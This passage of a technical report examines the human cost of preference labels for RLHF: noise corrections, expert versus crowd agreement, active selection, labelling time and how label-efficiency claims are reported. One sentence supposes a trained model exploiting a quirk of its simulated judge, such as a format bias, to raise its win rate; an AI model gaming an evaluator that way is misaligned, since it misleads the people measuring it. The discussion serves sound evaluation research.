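The error rate may also vary from pair to pair. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) treats label flips as more likely when two options are close, and describes this as more realistic than a constant rate. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), agreement was higher when people compared more distinct systems, so a form of label tested on easy pairs could look more reliable than one tested on harder pairs.

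Labelling errors remove a larger share of the information when one answer is clearly preferred. If error-free labels would favour one answer 95% of the time, a 10% error rate leaves about 25% of the information, compared with 64% when the two answers are close.

Differences in taste cause the biggest problem. Suppose 70% of users prefer short answers, 30% prefer long ones, and every labeller reports their own preference perfectly. Two labellers chosen at random agree 58% of the time, so the formula values each label at 0.16 even though nobody has made a mistake. If the aim is to learn what users prefer, each label is a fair sample of one person's opinion. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes this as the usual assumption behind preference training.

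A team that trusted the formula here might pay for slower labels, which wouldn't help. It might also tell all its labelers to prefer short answers. Agreement would rise and each label would look much cheaper, but the team would no longer know that 30% of users want something else.

Majority votes hide the same information. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models, including ones trained on majority votes, favoured one answer about as strongly when labellers had split as when they had agreed.

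Repeats offer a way to separate slips from taste. Let a be the agreement between two people, r the share of repeats on which people agree with themselves, and g the agreement two people would reach if nobody slipped. For random slips,

2a − 1 = (2r − 1) × (2g − 1)

If two people agree on 55% of pairs and each repeats 82% of their own choices, then 2g − 1 is 0.10/0.64, or about 0.16. Without slips, they would still agree on only 58% of pairs, so nearly all their disagreement is stable. For learning what users prefer, the right correction is 0.64, from the repeats, rather than 0.10, from the agreement between people. But this method counts consistent mistakes as taste, so the project still needs some pairs with known answers.

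### Experts against crowdworkers

A project might hire experts to avoid these problems. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tested how much the choice of annotators matters, using 10,461 comparisons from MultiPref. Two crowdworkers and two experts had judged each pair. The experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field (Kaufmann et al., *ResponseRank*).

The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items, but they could call a tie as well as pick a winner. With three possible answers, chance agreement can be well below half. The formula gives a value of about zero for their 49.9% agreement, but this doesn't show that they were guessing. A winner against a tie is also a much milder disagreement than two opposite winners.

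Jha compared experts with crowdworkers only on the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The groups gave different answers on 23.6% of these items and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. These items are probably easier than average, so the rate of opposite winners across the whole dataset may be higher. That rate is uncertain, ranging from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule for settling split votes.

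Despite this, both groups ranked the six AI models in the dataset in the same order, because many individual differences cancel out in an average. Jha attributes this partly to luck, calculating that with ten models spread over the same range of scores, switching groups would have an 86% chance of changing the order. Reward models may be more affected by these differences because they train on individual labels, but the study didn't test this.

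None of these figures shows that the experts were right. Experts may catch factual mistakes that crowdworkers miss, but they may also like more technical answers than ordinary users do. Before paying several times as much for experts, a project should test both groups on some pairs with known mistakes. If experts cost three times as much per label, each label needs to carry three times as much information to justify the price. This is impossible if crowdworkers err 10% of the time, because even perfect labels would carry only 1.6 times as much information as theirs. If crowdworkers err 30% of the time, experts would be worth the price if their error rate were below about 15%.

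### Each form has its own noise

People who are reliable with one form of label may be unreliable with another. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) showed this early on with seven people in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. The participants taught a program which routes across a grid were good, either by comparing two routes or by steering a route themselves (a demonstration). The paper uses a Bradley-Terry model of their choices, with the score gap multiplied by an extra number, β.

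A β of zero means random choices, and a high β means nearly perfect ones. The researchers estimated β separately for comparisons and demonstrations by asking people to pursue goals already given to the program. This is like testing people on questions with known answers.

People compared routes almost perfectly but were much less reliable at steering. Using the measured β for demonstrations, instead of a default of 1, helped the program learn the right goal. This helped especially when the program could select the form of feedback. In simulations, overestimating people's reliability did more harm than underestimating it, because the program gave too much weight to their mistakes.

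The researchers deliberately made steering difficult with slippery controls, so the study doesn't show that demonstrations are always noisier. It also left out the time each form took. Anyone estimating costs should measure error separately for each form and use the more pessimistic figure when unsure.

Several earlier studies found different error rates for ratings and comparisons, but Dsouza and Kovatchev found little difference. Their labellers judged 720 pairs both ways. Kappa was 0.38 for preferences derived from the ratings and 0.40 for direct comparisons. However, different pairs were ambiguous in each form. The overlap was only 0.25, on a scale where 1 means that the same items were ambiguous in both.

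Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the form of the task than on the items. But random mistakes would also produce a low overlap, because only two people judged each item and one mistake could make an item look ambiguous. Having people repeat the task in the same form would show how much of the change was due to chance.

### How many judgments a close contest takes

Errors are most expensive when the real difference is small. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for comparing two AI models. If people prefer one model's answers in a share 1/2 + δ of judgments, leaving out ties, the number needed is about

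n = 2.63 / δ²

A test with a 90% chance of detecting a difference between two models at the usual 5% significance threshold requires about 731 judgments if one model wins 56% of the time, and about 2,900 if it wins 53%.

Lee applied the rule to Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes for a winner, six had win rates between 40% and 60%. The typical lead among these six was 7.2 points, for which the rule gives 506 judgments.

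Ties add to labeling time, and they are most common between closely matched models, where a project needs the most votes. They made up 11.4% of votes for a typical pair of models and 21.1% for a typical close pair. At the higher rate, getting 506 votes that pick a winner would take about 640 judgments, or nearly 11 hours at one minute each.

The observed lead already reflects voters' errors, so applying the noise correction to these numbers would count those errors twice. The correction can still show how many votes better labels would save. If voters agreed 70% of the time and all disagreement were error, the lead with error-free votes would be 11.4 points instead of 7.2, and about 200 votes would be enough.

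### A second opinion or a new pair

Many projects have several people judge each item and keep the majority answer. This makes each answer more reliable, but the same money could buy labels on new items. The table compares the two options using the noise correction, assuming each labeller is wrong 20% of the time.

| Labels bought | How the project uses them | Units of information |
|---|---|---|
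| 2 | One on each of two pairs | 0.72 |
| 2 | Both on the same pair | 0.53 |
| 3 | One on each of three pairs | 1.08 |
| 3 | A majority vote on one pair | 0.63 |

A second label on the same pair adds 0.17 units, less than half the 0.36 units that a label on a new pair adds. The second label matches the first 68% of the time. Otherwise the two labels disagree, and the project has no answer for that pair.

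In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved a general version of this for tests that compare two classifiers, which are programs that sort items into two groups. With a large enough budget, collecting one label on each of many items is more likely to identify the better classifier than taking majority votes on fewer items. They also searched more than four billion combinations of settings and found no exception with smaller budgets.

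If each labeller is right with probability q, a majority vote of three multiplies the signal, 2q − 1, by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5. To justify tripling the cost, the vote would have to multiply the signal by at least √3, or about 1.73.

When 20% of labels are wrong, it is better to buy a second label for an existing pair than to add a new pair if preparing the new pair costs more than about 1.1 times as much as labelling it. Preparation is unlikely to cost that much when a model can generate both answers in seconds, but it could well do so when a doctor has to write each question.

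The result for tests may not carry over to training. One earlier study that Dorner and Hardt review found that repeated labels were better for some simple models when the labels were very noisy. Another found that single labels were better for fine-tuning language models with realistic noise. A third found that when disagreement is common, training on each label separately works better than merging an example's labels into one.

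Differences in taste are a stronger reason to ask several people. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for how each labeller behaved across items raised the best number of labellers per item from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another. These figures are for tests of AI models, not training data, but they show that two or three opinions can be far from representing a population.

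For most training sets, a reasonable compromise is to have two people judge a random sample and one person judge everything else. About 320 shared pairs are enough to measure an agreement rate of around 70% to within 5 points. At a minute per label, the second opinions take a little over five hours. Asking people to repeat some of their own choices a few days later takes even less time, and without those repeats researchers can't tell whether a low agreement rate comes from slips.

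## Choosing which items people label

A project can also save labels by choosing which pairs people see. In active selection, usually called active learning, a program estimates how much the model would learn from a label on each pair and sends labellers the pairs from which it would learn most. This usually reduces the number of labels needed, but the selected pairs are often hard. People may take longer over them and make more mistakes, so the hours of work can fall by much less than the number of labels.

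### How a program picks the pairs

Developers train a model on a small set of labels, use it to score the unlabelled pairs, send a batch to labellers, then retrain the model and repeat. The simplest rule for choosing the batch, uncertainty sampling, picks the pairs in which each answer's predicted chance of winning is closest to 50%. If the model gives an answer a 98% chance of winning, a labeller will almost certainly confirm it.

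A prediction of 50% can mean that the model has something to learn or that the two answers are equally good. Comparing several models helps distinguish these cases. Suppose two reward models judge the answers about red wine on wool, and one gives A a 90% chance of winning while the other gives it 10%. The average is 50%, so the labeller's pick carries 1 bit of information, the same as a fair coin flip. On average, 0.47 bits of that is noise, which would remain even if we knew which model was right. The other 0.53 bits help show which model is right. If both models had predicted 50%, the pick would still carry 1 bit, but all of it would be noise.

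Selecting pairs on which reward models disagree therefore avoids some of the toss-ups, which are slow to judge and teach the model little, but it doesn't avoid hard pairs in general. Two reward models may disagree because one answer contains a small, easily missed mistake in otherwise better advice, and a labeller also needs time to find that mistake.

### Fewer labels, but slower ones

If a method needs g times fewer labels and each takes h times as long, it cuts the labelling hours by a factor of

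g / h

As an invented example, suppose ordinary training needs 10,000 randomly chosen comparisons at 60 seconds each, or 167 hours. A selection method needs only 2,000 comparisons, but they take 150 seconds each, or 83 hours. The method uses one-fifth as many labels (g = 5), but each takes 2.5 times as long (h = 2.5), so it halves the hours. A chart of performance against the number of labels would show a fivefold saving.

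Labelling mistakes can shrink the saving further. Suppose two labellers agree on 82% of random pairs but only 68% of selected ones, and all the disagreement is random error. The noise correction in the previous section then gives each selected label 0.36 units of information instead of 0.64. If the researchers measured g with labels that were equally reliable on all pairs, the project would need about 1.8 times as many selected labels as they predicted. That would bring the total to 148 hours and remove nearly all of the saving.

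Simulations tend to miss both effects. A simulated labeller, like the one behind the tenfold saving in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, doesn't take longer to label a hard pair.

### What language researchers found when they used a clock

Researchers who label text for grammar and meaning ran into this problem about twenty years ago. In *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task* (Hachey, Alex and Becker, 2005), two people labelled names in astronomy texts. They agreed less often and took longer per word on the passages that a program had selected. Longer passages alone can't explain the extra time, because it was measured per word.

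Baldridge and Palmer (2009), in *How well does active learning actually work?*, showed how much the measured benefit of active learning depends on the unit used to count labelling effort. Their task was to label the parts of words in Uspanteko, a Mayan language. In a simulation, uncertainty sampling reduced the average error by 7.86% compared with random selection when they counted effort in clauses. The reduction was only 4.55% when they counted word parts, because the program had favoured long clauses. For English the reduction was 1.56%, counted in words, and for Swedish there was none.

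They then timed two linguists, who each labelled 56 rounds of 60 clauses. One was an expert who had worked extensively on Uspanteko, and the other was new to the language and used a dictionary. The newcomer's best method, random clauses with suggested labels, seemed to beat the expert's unaided work on uncertain clauses when effort was measured in word parts, but the expert was clearly ahead when it was measured in time. Selecting uncertain clauses helped the expert, who learned little from suggestions, but the newcomer did better with random clauses. The same selection method can therefore save time for one labeller and waste it for another, though with one person at each level, the study can't show that expertise caused the difference.

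Some studies that measured time have favoured selection. In *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008) used a model of labelling time to compare sampling methods for part-of-speech tagging. Reaching 96.5% accuracy took 77% fewer hours than with random selection. In the same year, Settles and colleagues found that labelling time varied with both the item and the person. According to Baldridge and Palmer, they also showed that taking this time into account could make selection more effective, although it was still difficult to predict.

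These results led to a different selection rule, often called return on investment, which divides the expected benefit of a label by its expected cost. Suppose one pair is expected to provide 0.8 bits and take 120 seconds, and another is expected to provide 0.5 bits and take 45 seconds. The first is more informative, but the second provides more information per second (0.011 bits against 0.007), so the program should pick it.

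Before anyone labels an item, the rule needs an estimate of how long labelling it will take. Length is an obvious predictor, but it isn't enough on its own. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of sorting medical articles by relevance, where the time also depends on the article's complexity and on who reads it.

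Despite this work, most studies kept measuring cost by the number of labels. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Strubell and Hovy, 2022) reports that studies usually assume every item costs the same to label, and says that actual labelling time is probably the best measure. It also describes two drawbacks that random selection avoids. Labellers may have to wait while the model retrains between rounds, and labels chosen for one model may help another very little, or even less than random labels would. The second drawback matters for preference data because developers often reuse the data after replacing the model used to select it.

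### The most information per second

*Beyond Labels* (February 2026) applies the return-on-investment rule to the form of the question as well as the items. The task was to teach a program which words are positive and which are negative. The program could ask three kinds of question:

- Is this word positive or negative?
- Which word in this set is the most positive (or the most negative), and is that word itself positive or negative?
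- What is the order of these words from most to least positive, and where do the negative ones begin?

The researchers first measured how long the questions take. They recruited 101 people through Prolific, showed them sets of two to eight words, and excluded anyone who failed a check question. Straight lines fitted the remaining times better than the curves they tried. For a set of n words, the expected time in seconds is

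picking: 4.01 + 0.63 × n

ranking: −0.32 + 4.41 × n

An extra word adds little time to picking because people only have to read it. In a ranking they also have to place it.

The researchers next estimated how much information each kind of question provides. The program keeps a range of plausible classifiers and looks for words that they classify differently, as in the example with two reward models. The researchers found that the ratio of information between two kinds of question stayed about the same throughout training, so they could estimate it once, divide by the expected time, and choose the question with the most information per second.

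For picking, the program learned the most per second from sets of three words. Picking from ten taught it more per question but less per second. For ranking, the amount learned per second kept rising up to ten words, the largest set considered, and ranking ten words was the best choice overall. This result depends on how long people take to respond in a given interface. Under a different set of assumed response times, picking from two words was best.

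The paper's figures for sets of four words are enough to work out g and h. The last column is the time per question multiplied by the number of questions.

| Question | Time | Questions to reach 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.37 s | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick from four words | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs 85% fewer questions than labelling single words, but each question takes 4.0 times as long, so it saves 42% of the time. Picking needs more than twice as many questions as ranking but takes slightly less time in total. When the question is chosen for information per second, the reported time saving is more than 57%.

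The number of questions fell mostly because of their format. With random sets of four words, ranking took 315 questions, so choosing the words carefully gave a g of only about 1.6.

The time savings are less certain than the fall in the number of questions. The learning was simulated with answers drawn from published scores for each word, so nobody ranked ten words hundreds of times. The estimate of about 44 seconds for ranking ten words comes from extending the line beyond the eight words that people saw. The study didn't time single-word labels either, and its figure of 4.37 seconds matches the average of the two lines at n = 1. If people need only 2.5 seconds to label a word, ranking four words saves no time.

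Discarded work also adds to the time each method takes. Of the 101 people, 83 passed the checks for picking but only 63 passed those for ranking. If a project paid everyone and dropped the work of those who failed, ranking four words would take 88 minutes of people's time per usable set of answers, and picking would take 62. The checks were strict, since one wrong answer in five was enough to exclude someone, and there are more ways to get a ranking wrong. A project with looser checks would discard less work but train on more mistakes.

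The researchers also tested whether harder questions took longer. They compared questions the program had selected at the start of training, around round 200, and around round 1,000, and found no difference in time after adjusting for the number of words. This is an exception to the earlier findings, but the comparison didn't include randomly chosen words, and single words take almost no reading, unlike chatbot answers.

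In a second simulation, on the beauty of landscape photographs, ranking needed 84% fewer questions than labelling to reach 63% accuracy. Nobody timed how long people took to rank or label the photographs, but ranking would save time if ranking a set took less than about six times as long as labelling one photograph.

### Splitting the work between people and AI

A project can also have an AI model label most pairs and send people only those the AI is likely to get wrong. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on those labels. They then sorted the pairs by how much higher the reward model scored the answer GPT-4o had picked than the other answer.

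Where the answer GPT-4o picked scored much higher than the other, they trusted the label. Where it scored much lower, they assumed GPT-4o was wrong and reversed the label without asking anyone. People labelled the pairs with score gaps just above those in that second group. The next reward model trained on these human labels, each repeated four times to give it more weight, and on the AI labels that looked safest. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the last reward model labelled the whole dataset.

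People labelled 6% of 161,000 chatbot conversations and 7% of 93,000 Reddit summaries. On the conversations, accuracy rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6% for the reward model. A language model trained on the final labels beat its starting point in 58.1% of comparisons, according to an AI judge. That win rate was 55.7% when people labelled every pair and 52.5% when they labelled the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

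Xu and colleagues describe this as 6–7% of the human effort, but no one labelled anything for the experiment. The team took the "human" labels from existing datasets and altered some of them. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed the labels it disagreed with, which were 25% of those on conversations and 20% of those on summaries. They treated the resulting set as the correct answers. Each label counted as human effort therefore drew on patterns in the full set of human labels, which a new project wouldn't have.

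The team had a good reason for the change, since models trained on the altered labels did better. It also argues that people would make fewer mistakes if they had fewer pairs to label. That is plausible, but they would probably do so by spending longer on each pair, which raises h. The team also notes that human mistakes tend to be mixed in with the hard pairs its method selects, so real labels would probably be least reliable on those pairs.

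Their return-on-investment figures have the same gap. Per label, selected labels improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as random ones on conversations and 5.3 times as much on summaries. If a selected pair took twice as long to label as a random one, the return per hour would be about 8 times and 2.7 times as high.

*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024), from the research institute Ai2, describes a different way of dividing the work. The team trained a small statistical model to predict how well a reward model would score on a standard test. Its inputs were counts of the kinds of pairs that went to people, such as pairs with long prompts or very similar answers. The team used it to compare many ways of splitting a dataset without training a reward model on each, then chose the split with the highest predicted score.

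On MultiPref, the set of about 10,000 pairs that crowdworkers and experts had judged, a mix with about 37% human labels did better than having people label every pair. The pairs that gained most from human judgment were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that AI can handle the simple pairs and that the most complex may be at least as hard for people. A router like this may therefore send people fewer pairs that take extremely long to judge than one that only looks for AI mistakes. However, the team needed both human and AI labels for the same pairs to train the router, so a new project would avoid that work only if a router trained on one dataset also worked on another.

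Neither study reports how long people took to label the pairs still assigned to them. Labelling only those pairs must take less time than labelling the whole dataset. The table shows what share of the original hours would remain if those pairs were slower to label than the rest.

| Time per selected pair, relative to the other pairs | People label 6% | People label 37% |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 6% of the hours | 37% of the hours |
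| Twice as long | 11% | 54% |
| Three times as long | 16% | 64% |
| Five times as long | 24% | 75% |

When people label 6% of the items, the saving is large in every row. When they label 37%, it could be from 25% to 63% of the hours, and building the router could use up much of that.

### One price for easy and hard items

The TikTok study, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (April 2026), shows how a budget can leave out the extra time that slower items take. It prices 530 labels for actively selected comments at $44, using the same average of $0.083 per comment that it uses to price labels for 3,800 unselected comments at $316.

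The program only simulated the selection, because people had already labelled all 3,800 comments and the program revealed a label whenever it selected a comment. The study therefore has no separate labelling cost for the selected comments. The comments were short, with a median of 14 words across the wider collection, so reading times probably varied little. But their difficulty did vary. Two people agreed 56–69% of the time on the most contested topics, compared with more than 90% on the clearest ones.

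The average also includes the repeated judgments on the test comments, while each training comment had only one labeller. At $0.051 per judgment, labelling 530 comments would cost $27, or $41 if the selected comments took 50% longer. The published $44 is close to $41 only by coincidence.

Selection helped little in this study. With 530 human labels, the most consistent method scored 0.2 to 2.6 points higher than random selection, depending on the classifier, and the researchers concluded that no method was reliably better. They suspect that an earlier AI filter, which removed comments unrelated to immigration, had already done most of the useful selecting. When g is close to 1, selection takes more total labeling time than random picking if the selected items are even slightly slower to label.

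A small pilot can measure h before a project commits to a selection method. The same labellers judge 100 selected and 100 random pairs in mixed order, without knowing which are which, and repeat some of them later to check consistency. At the invented times of 150 and 60 seconds, this takes about six hours plus the repeats. It should show whether selected pairs take about the same time or twice as long. The project should repeat the pilot in a later round, because the program will be selecting different pairs and the labellers will have had more practice.

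## How to report and compare claims of label efficiency

A paper reporting that a method saves labels should include two charts of the model's performance, one against the number of labels and one against human hours. The first shows how much the model improves per label, and the second accounts for how long the labeling took. Comparisons between methods should mainly use hours to target, the total human hours needed to bring a model to a stated level of performance.

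These hours cover every judgment people made, including second opinions and labels the project later discarded, as well as review, training and qualification tests. A project that logs the time of each label can draw both charts from the same data. Asghari and colleagues recommend a logarithmic axis for the number of labels, because a linear one hides differences in how methods improve. A logarithmic axis also works for hours, because if every label takes 1.5 times as long, the curve shifts right but keeps its shape.

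### Choosing the target

How many labels a method saves depends on the performance target. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) presents ADPO, a method that requests labels only for pairs the model is unsure about and trains on the model's own predictions for the rest. The paper reports better performance than ordinary DPO with about half the labels. The scores below are averages over six standard tests.

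| Method | Labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| DPO, at an earlier point in training | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO, with fewer requests for labels | 24,000 | 58.59 |

DPO gained only 0.06 points from the last 26,300 labels, after the first 35,700. For a target score of about 58.6, DPO needs 35,700 labels and ADPO needs 24,000, so the saving is 1.5-fold instead of 1.9-fold. DPO never reaches 59, so no saving can be calculated for that target.

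Researchers should fix the target score before the experiment, at a level the baseline reaches while it is still improving. They should also report results for a lower and a higher target. When scores are close, they need to repeat the training several times to show that the ranking isn't due to chance.

### What a report needs

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Label form | What labellers recorded and which answers they could give, including ties |
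| Labellers | People or a simulation, and for people, their number, training and expertise |
| Labelling time | Mean and median per label, when the clock started and stopped, and which times the researchers excluded |
| Number of labels | How many the project collected, discarded and repeated |
| Agreement | How often labellers agreed with each other and with themselves, and how ties counted |
| Total hours and pay | All human hours, with set-up listed separately, and the hourly rate |
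| Baseline | How the researchers chose and tuned the method they compared against |
| Type of evidence | Which results came from people, which from simulation and which from extrapolation |

The entry for labelling time can be short. He and colleagues timed each judgment from the start of an item to the final choice and removed idle pauses of more than 30 seconds. For 2,100 judgments of harmlessness, the mean was 56.2 seconds and the median 48.0. From these figures, a reader can work out that the judgments took about 33 hours in total and that a few slow items raised the mean.

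A total cost is much less useful without the hours it paid for. Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on their summarisation data and human evaluations. At their reported times, labelling the 5,000 training posts took about 610 hours. Dividing the total by those hours gives $66 an hour, but the total also covers the evaluations, so the actual hourly rate is unknown. They do report agreement, which was 70% between labellers and 81% between labellers and the researchers on selected comparisons.

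### Existing standards rarely ask for time

Several standards for documenting labelled data already cover much of this list. *Data Cards* (2022), a template for describing datasets, comes closest to covering time. It has fields for the number of labellers, their expertise and training, and average cost per task. Adding average time per task would take one more line.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) has questions about pay, instructions, platform choice and disagreement between labellers. It advises researchers to estimate the time per item carefully so that they pay fairly, but none of its questions asks for that estimate. The annotation section of *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) records whether people or AI models gave the labels and whether they had instructions, rubrics and examples.

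NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, uses a checklist to ask authors for the instructions they gave participants, screenshots where applicable, and details of any pay. Authors can answer "yes" without giving much detail. In *A³Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI understands aggression in videos, the answer is "yes", but the justification mentions neither pay nor time.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 language technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. An AI model extracted the details, and it matched the researchers' agreed answers about as well as two people matched each other. The papers reported the number of items for about 86% of tasks, but provided usable guidelines for only 34% and mentioned labeller training for only 19%. Neither the study's 26 categories nor its list of recommended details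 includes time per item.

Papers should state total hours explicitly, as Kunilovskaya and colleagues' account of their own work shows. They put the professors' share at about 10 hours and say that the postdoctoral researchers, doctoral students and master's students "each contributed approximately 50 hours overall". This could mean 50 hours per group, for a total of 160, or 50 hours per person, for a total of 510. The estimated cost of €6,300 is €39 an hour for the lower total and €12 for the higher, so the lower total is more plausible.

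Adding an item to a checklist may not change much by itself. The study found no clear increase in reporting after the field's main conferences introduced a checklist in 2022, and the earlier improvement slowed. Reviewers would probably have to require papers that claim to save human effort to report labelling times.

### How "Efficient Exploration at Scale" saves labels

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, makes one of the largest claims of label efficiency so far. Its method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of ordinary training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that one million labels would match ordinary training on a billion, a thousandfold gain. They say earlier research on choosing informative pairs reported two- to fivefold gains.

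The baseline, offline RLHF, collects all its labels on answers from the starting model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. The new method updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels, so later labels are collected on answers from an improved model.

The method also chooses which answers to compare. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs. The reward model has 100 small additional networks that each predict which answer in a pair would win, and the method picks the pair on which their predictions vary most.

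Frequent updates caused earlier methods to improve for a while and then collapse. The training signal for an answer is its predicted chance of beating another answer, minus one half. An answer with a 70% chance therefore gets +0.2 and the other gets −0.2. Asghari and colleagues found that adding a small positive number to every signal prevented the collapse.

### Applying the standard to the tenfold claim

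| Item | What the study provides |
|---|---|
| Label form | Strict comparisons |
| Labellers | A simulated labeller, built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Labelling time | None, because no people took part |
| Number of labels | Fewer than 20,000 against 200,000, with one choice per pair |
| Agreement | Not reported |
| Total hours and pay | None for the experiment, and not reported for the human data behind the simulator |
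| Baseline | Offline RLHF with models of similar size, plus two versions with more frequent updates |
| Type of evidence | Simulation for the tenfold gain, extrapolation for the thousandfold gain |

The simulated labeller is a reward model trained on real human choices. It scores both answers, turns the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and uses that probability to pick one at random. Asghari and colleagues argue that because Gemini 1.5 Pro is much larger than the models in training, its choices are complex enough for the results to have a good chance of carrying over to human labellers.

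That is a reasonable argument about how hard the preferences are to learn, but the simulation still makes learning easier in one respect, because the simulator's choices exactly follow the Bradley-Terry formula that the reward model assumes. Real labellers differ from each other, get tired and share biases, so their choices may not fit the formula as well.

The same simulator also scored the final models. The study's win rate is the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the simulator would prefer the trained model's answer to the starting model's. If the trained model had learned to exploit a quirk of the simulator, such as a bias toward a certain format, its win rate would also have risen. Human evaluators, or at least a different AI judge, would test the models more independently.

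The chart leaves out some judgments. Offline RLHF saved a copy of the language model every 160 batches and kept the one with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts. With 200,000 labels in batches of 64, that is about 20 copies and 20,000 further judgments. The researchers also used test prompts to tune the methods. These judgments cost almost nothing in a simulation, but a project with human judges would have to count the hours spent on them.

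Offline RLHF is a common baseline but not a strong one, since it never collects labels on the improved model's answers. Asghari and colleagues' version that updates after every batch but compares two randomly picked answers is a better test of whether choosing pairs helps. It also separates the effect of frequent updates on human time from the effect of choosing pairs. Choosing pairs on which predictions vary may well give people harder comparisons, but frequent updates need not.

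Asghari and colleagues give an example of how selecting informative pairs can give labellers more to read. The prompt is an article and a question about why the US government restricted gold ownership in 1933. The least informative pair of answers is two nearly identical sentences, about 60 words in total. The most informative pair has about 250 words, and both answers give the same main reason with different supporting detail. Including the prompt, a labeller would read about 450 words instead of 260, or 1.7 times as many. They chose this example because it is extreme, and a random pair would probably fall somewhere in between.

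### From tenfold to 2.2-fold

The next table shows how the tenfold saving could change with human labellers. In the example, a selected pair takes 1.5 times as long to label as an ordinary one and needs three opinions because people often disagree. The times and the number of labellers are invented.

| | Ordinary training | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Minutes per judgment | 1 | 1.5 |
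| Labellers per pair | 1 | 3 |
| Total hours | 3,333 | 1,500 |

The number of labelled pairs falls tenfold, but the hours fall only 2.2-fold (10 ÷ 4.5) because each pair takes 4.5 times as long on average. That would still save more than 1,800 hours. Under the same assumptions, a method that only halved the number of labels would more than double the hours.

The most pessimistic assumption in this example is that each pair needs three labellers. The simulator's choices were already noisy, and the method learned from one choice per pair. If people are as consistent as the simulator, one labeller per pair is enough and the saving is 6.7-fold.

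Frequent updates can also leave labellers waiting. Twenty thousand labels make about 313 batches of 64. If ten people wait two minutes after each batch, the waiting adds about 104 person-hours. A project could avoid this by preparing the next batch with a slightly older model, but this might reduce the benefit of the updates.

### How far the thousandfold claim stretches the data

The thousandfold gain comes from extending two curves. Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate after n labels with

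w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

where a is the number of labels at which the win rate is 50%, and b sets how quickly it rises after that. They fitted a and b separately for each method. When two such curves reach the same win rate, the number of labels the baseline needs is proportional to n^k, where k is the new method's b divided by the baseline's.

We can estimate k from the headline figures. The new method's labels rise 50-fold, from 20,000 to a million, while the baseline's rise 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to a billion, which implies that k is about 2.18. The projected gain is 1,000-fold at that value, but it would be 500-fold if k were 2.0 and about 230-fold if k were 1.8. A fairly small error in the fitted curves would therefore change the projected gain several-fold.

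The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, so a billion labels is 5,000 times as many as it could test. The formula also assumes that both methods keep improving towards a 100% win rate. If either levelled off earlier, the comparison at a million labels could be very different.

A billion one-minute labels would take about 16.7 million hours, or a year of full-time work for more than 8,000 people. Few, if any, developers would pay for that many labels, so the thousandfold figure mostly measures a hypothetical saving. A buyer would learn more from the performance achievable with a million labels, which would take about 16,700 hours.

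### The same questions for four other claims

| Claim | Who gave the labels | Human time | Baseline | Hours to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH-Wang and colleagues: marking passages is more than nine times faster per training pair | Four people | Measured, but means only | Plain comparisons | Not reported |
| Xu and colleagues: 6–7% of the human effort | Existing labels, partly altered by a model | Not measured | Labels on every pair, and on random pairs | Unknown |
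| *Beyond Labels*: more than 57% less time | A program using published word scores | Measured with 101 people, partly estimated | Labelling one word at a time | Estimated |
| *Selective Tie Learning*: 300 chosen ties beat 750 random ones | A program | Not measured | Random ties | Unknown |

*Beyond Labels* comes closest to the standard, because it converts the number of questions into the time needed to reach a stated accuracy. CH-Wang and colleagues measured time with real labellers but divided it by the number of training pairs, not by the improvement in the model. They report moderate agreement on which answer was better, with a kappa of 0.47 on 100 items that all four people labelled. To find the hours to target, they could train models on different amounts of each kind of label and compare the labelling hours needed to reach the same score.

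### Comparing claims when times are missing

Some comparisons are fair even without measuring labeling time. If two training methods use exactly the same labels, the human time is identical, and any difference in performance comes from the methods. If two methods use different numbers of randomly chosen pairs from one dataset, with the same form of label, the ratio of label counts is a good estimate of the ratio of labeling hours.

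The ratio is unreliable when one method selects its pairs, when the label forms differ, or when the studies used different tasks. In those cases, a reader can replace the missing times with a range. The saving in hours is the saving in labels divided by the relative time per judgment (the g/h rule) and by the relative number of labellers per pair. The table applies this calculation to the tenfold claim, with one labeller for each ordinary pair.

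| Time per selected pair, relative to an ordinary pair | One labeller per selected pair | Three labellers |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 1.5 times as long | 6.7-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 2.5 times as long | 4-fold | 1.3-fold |

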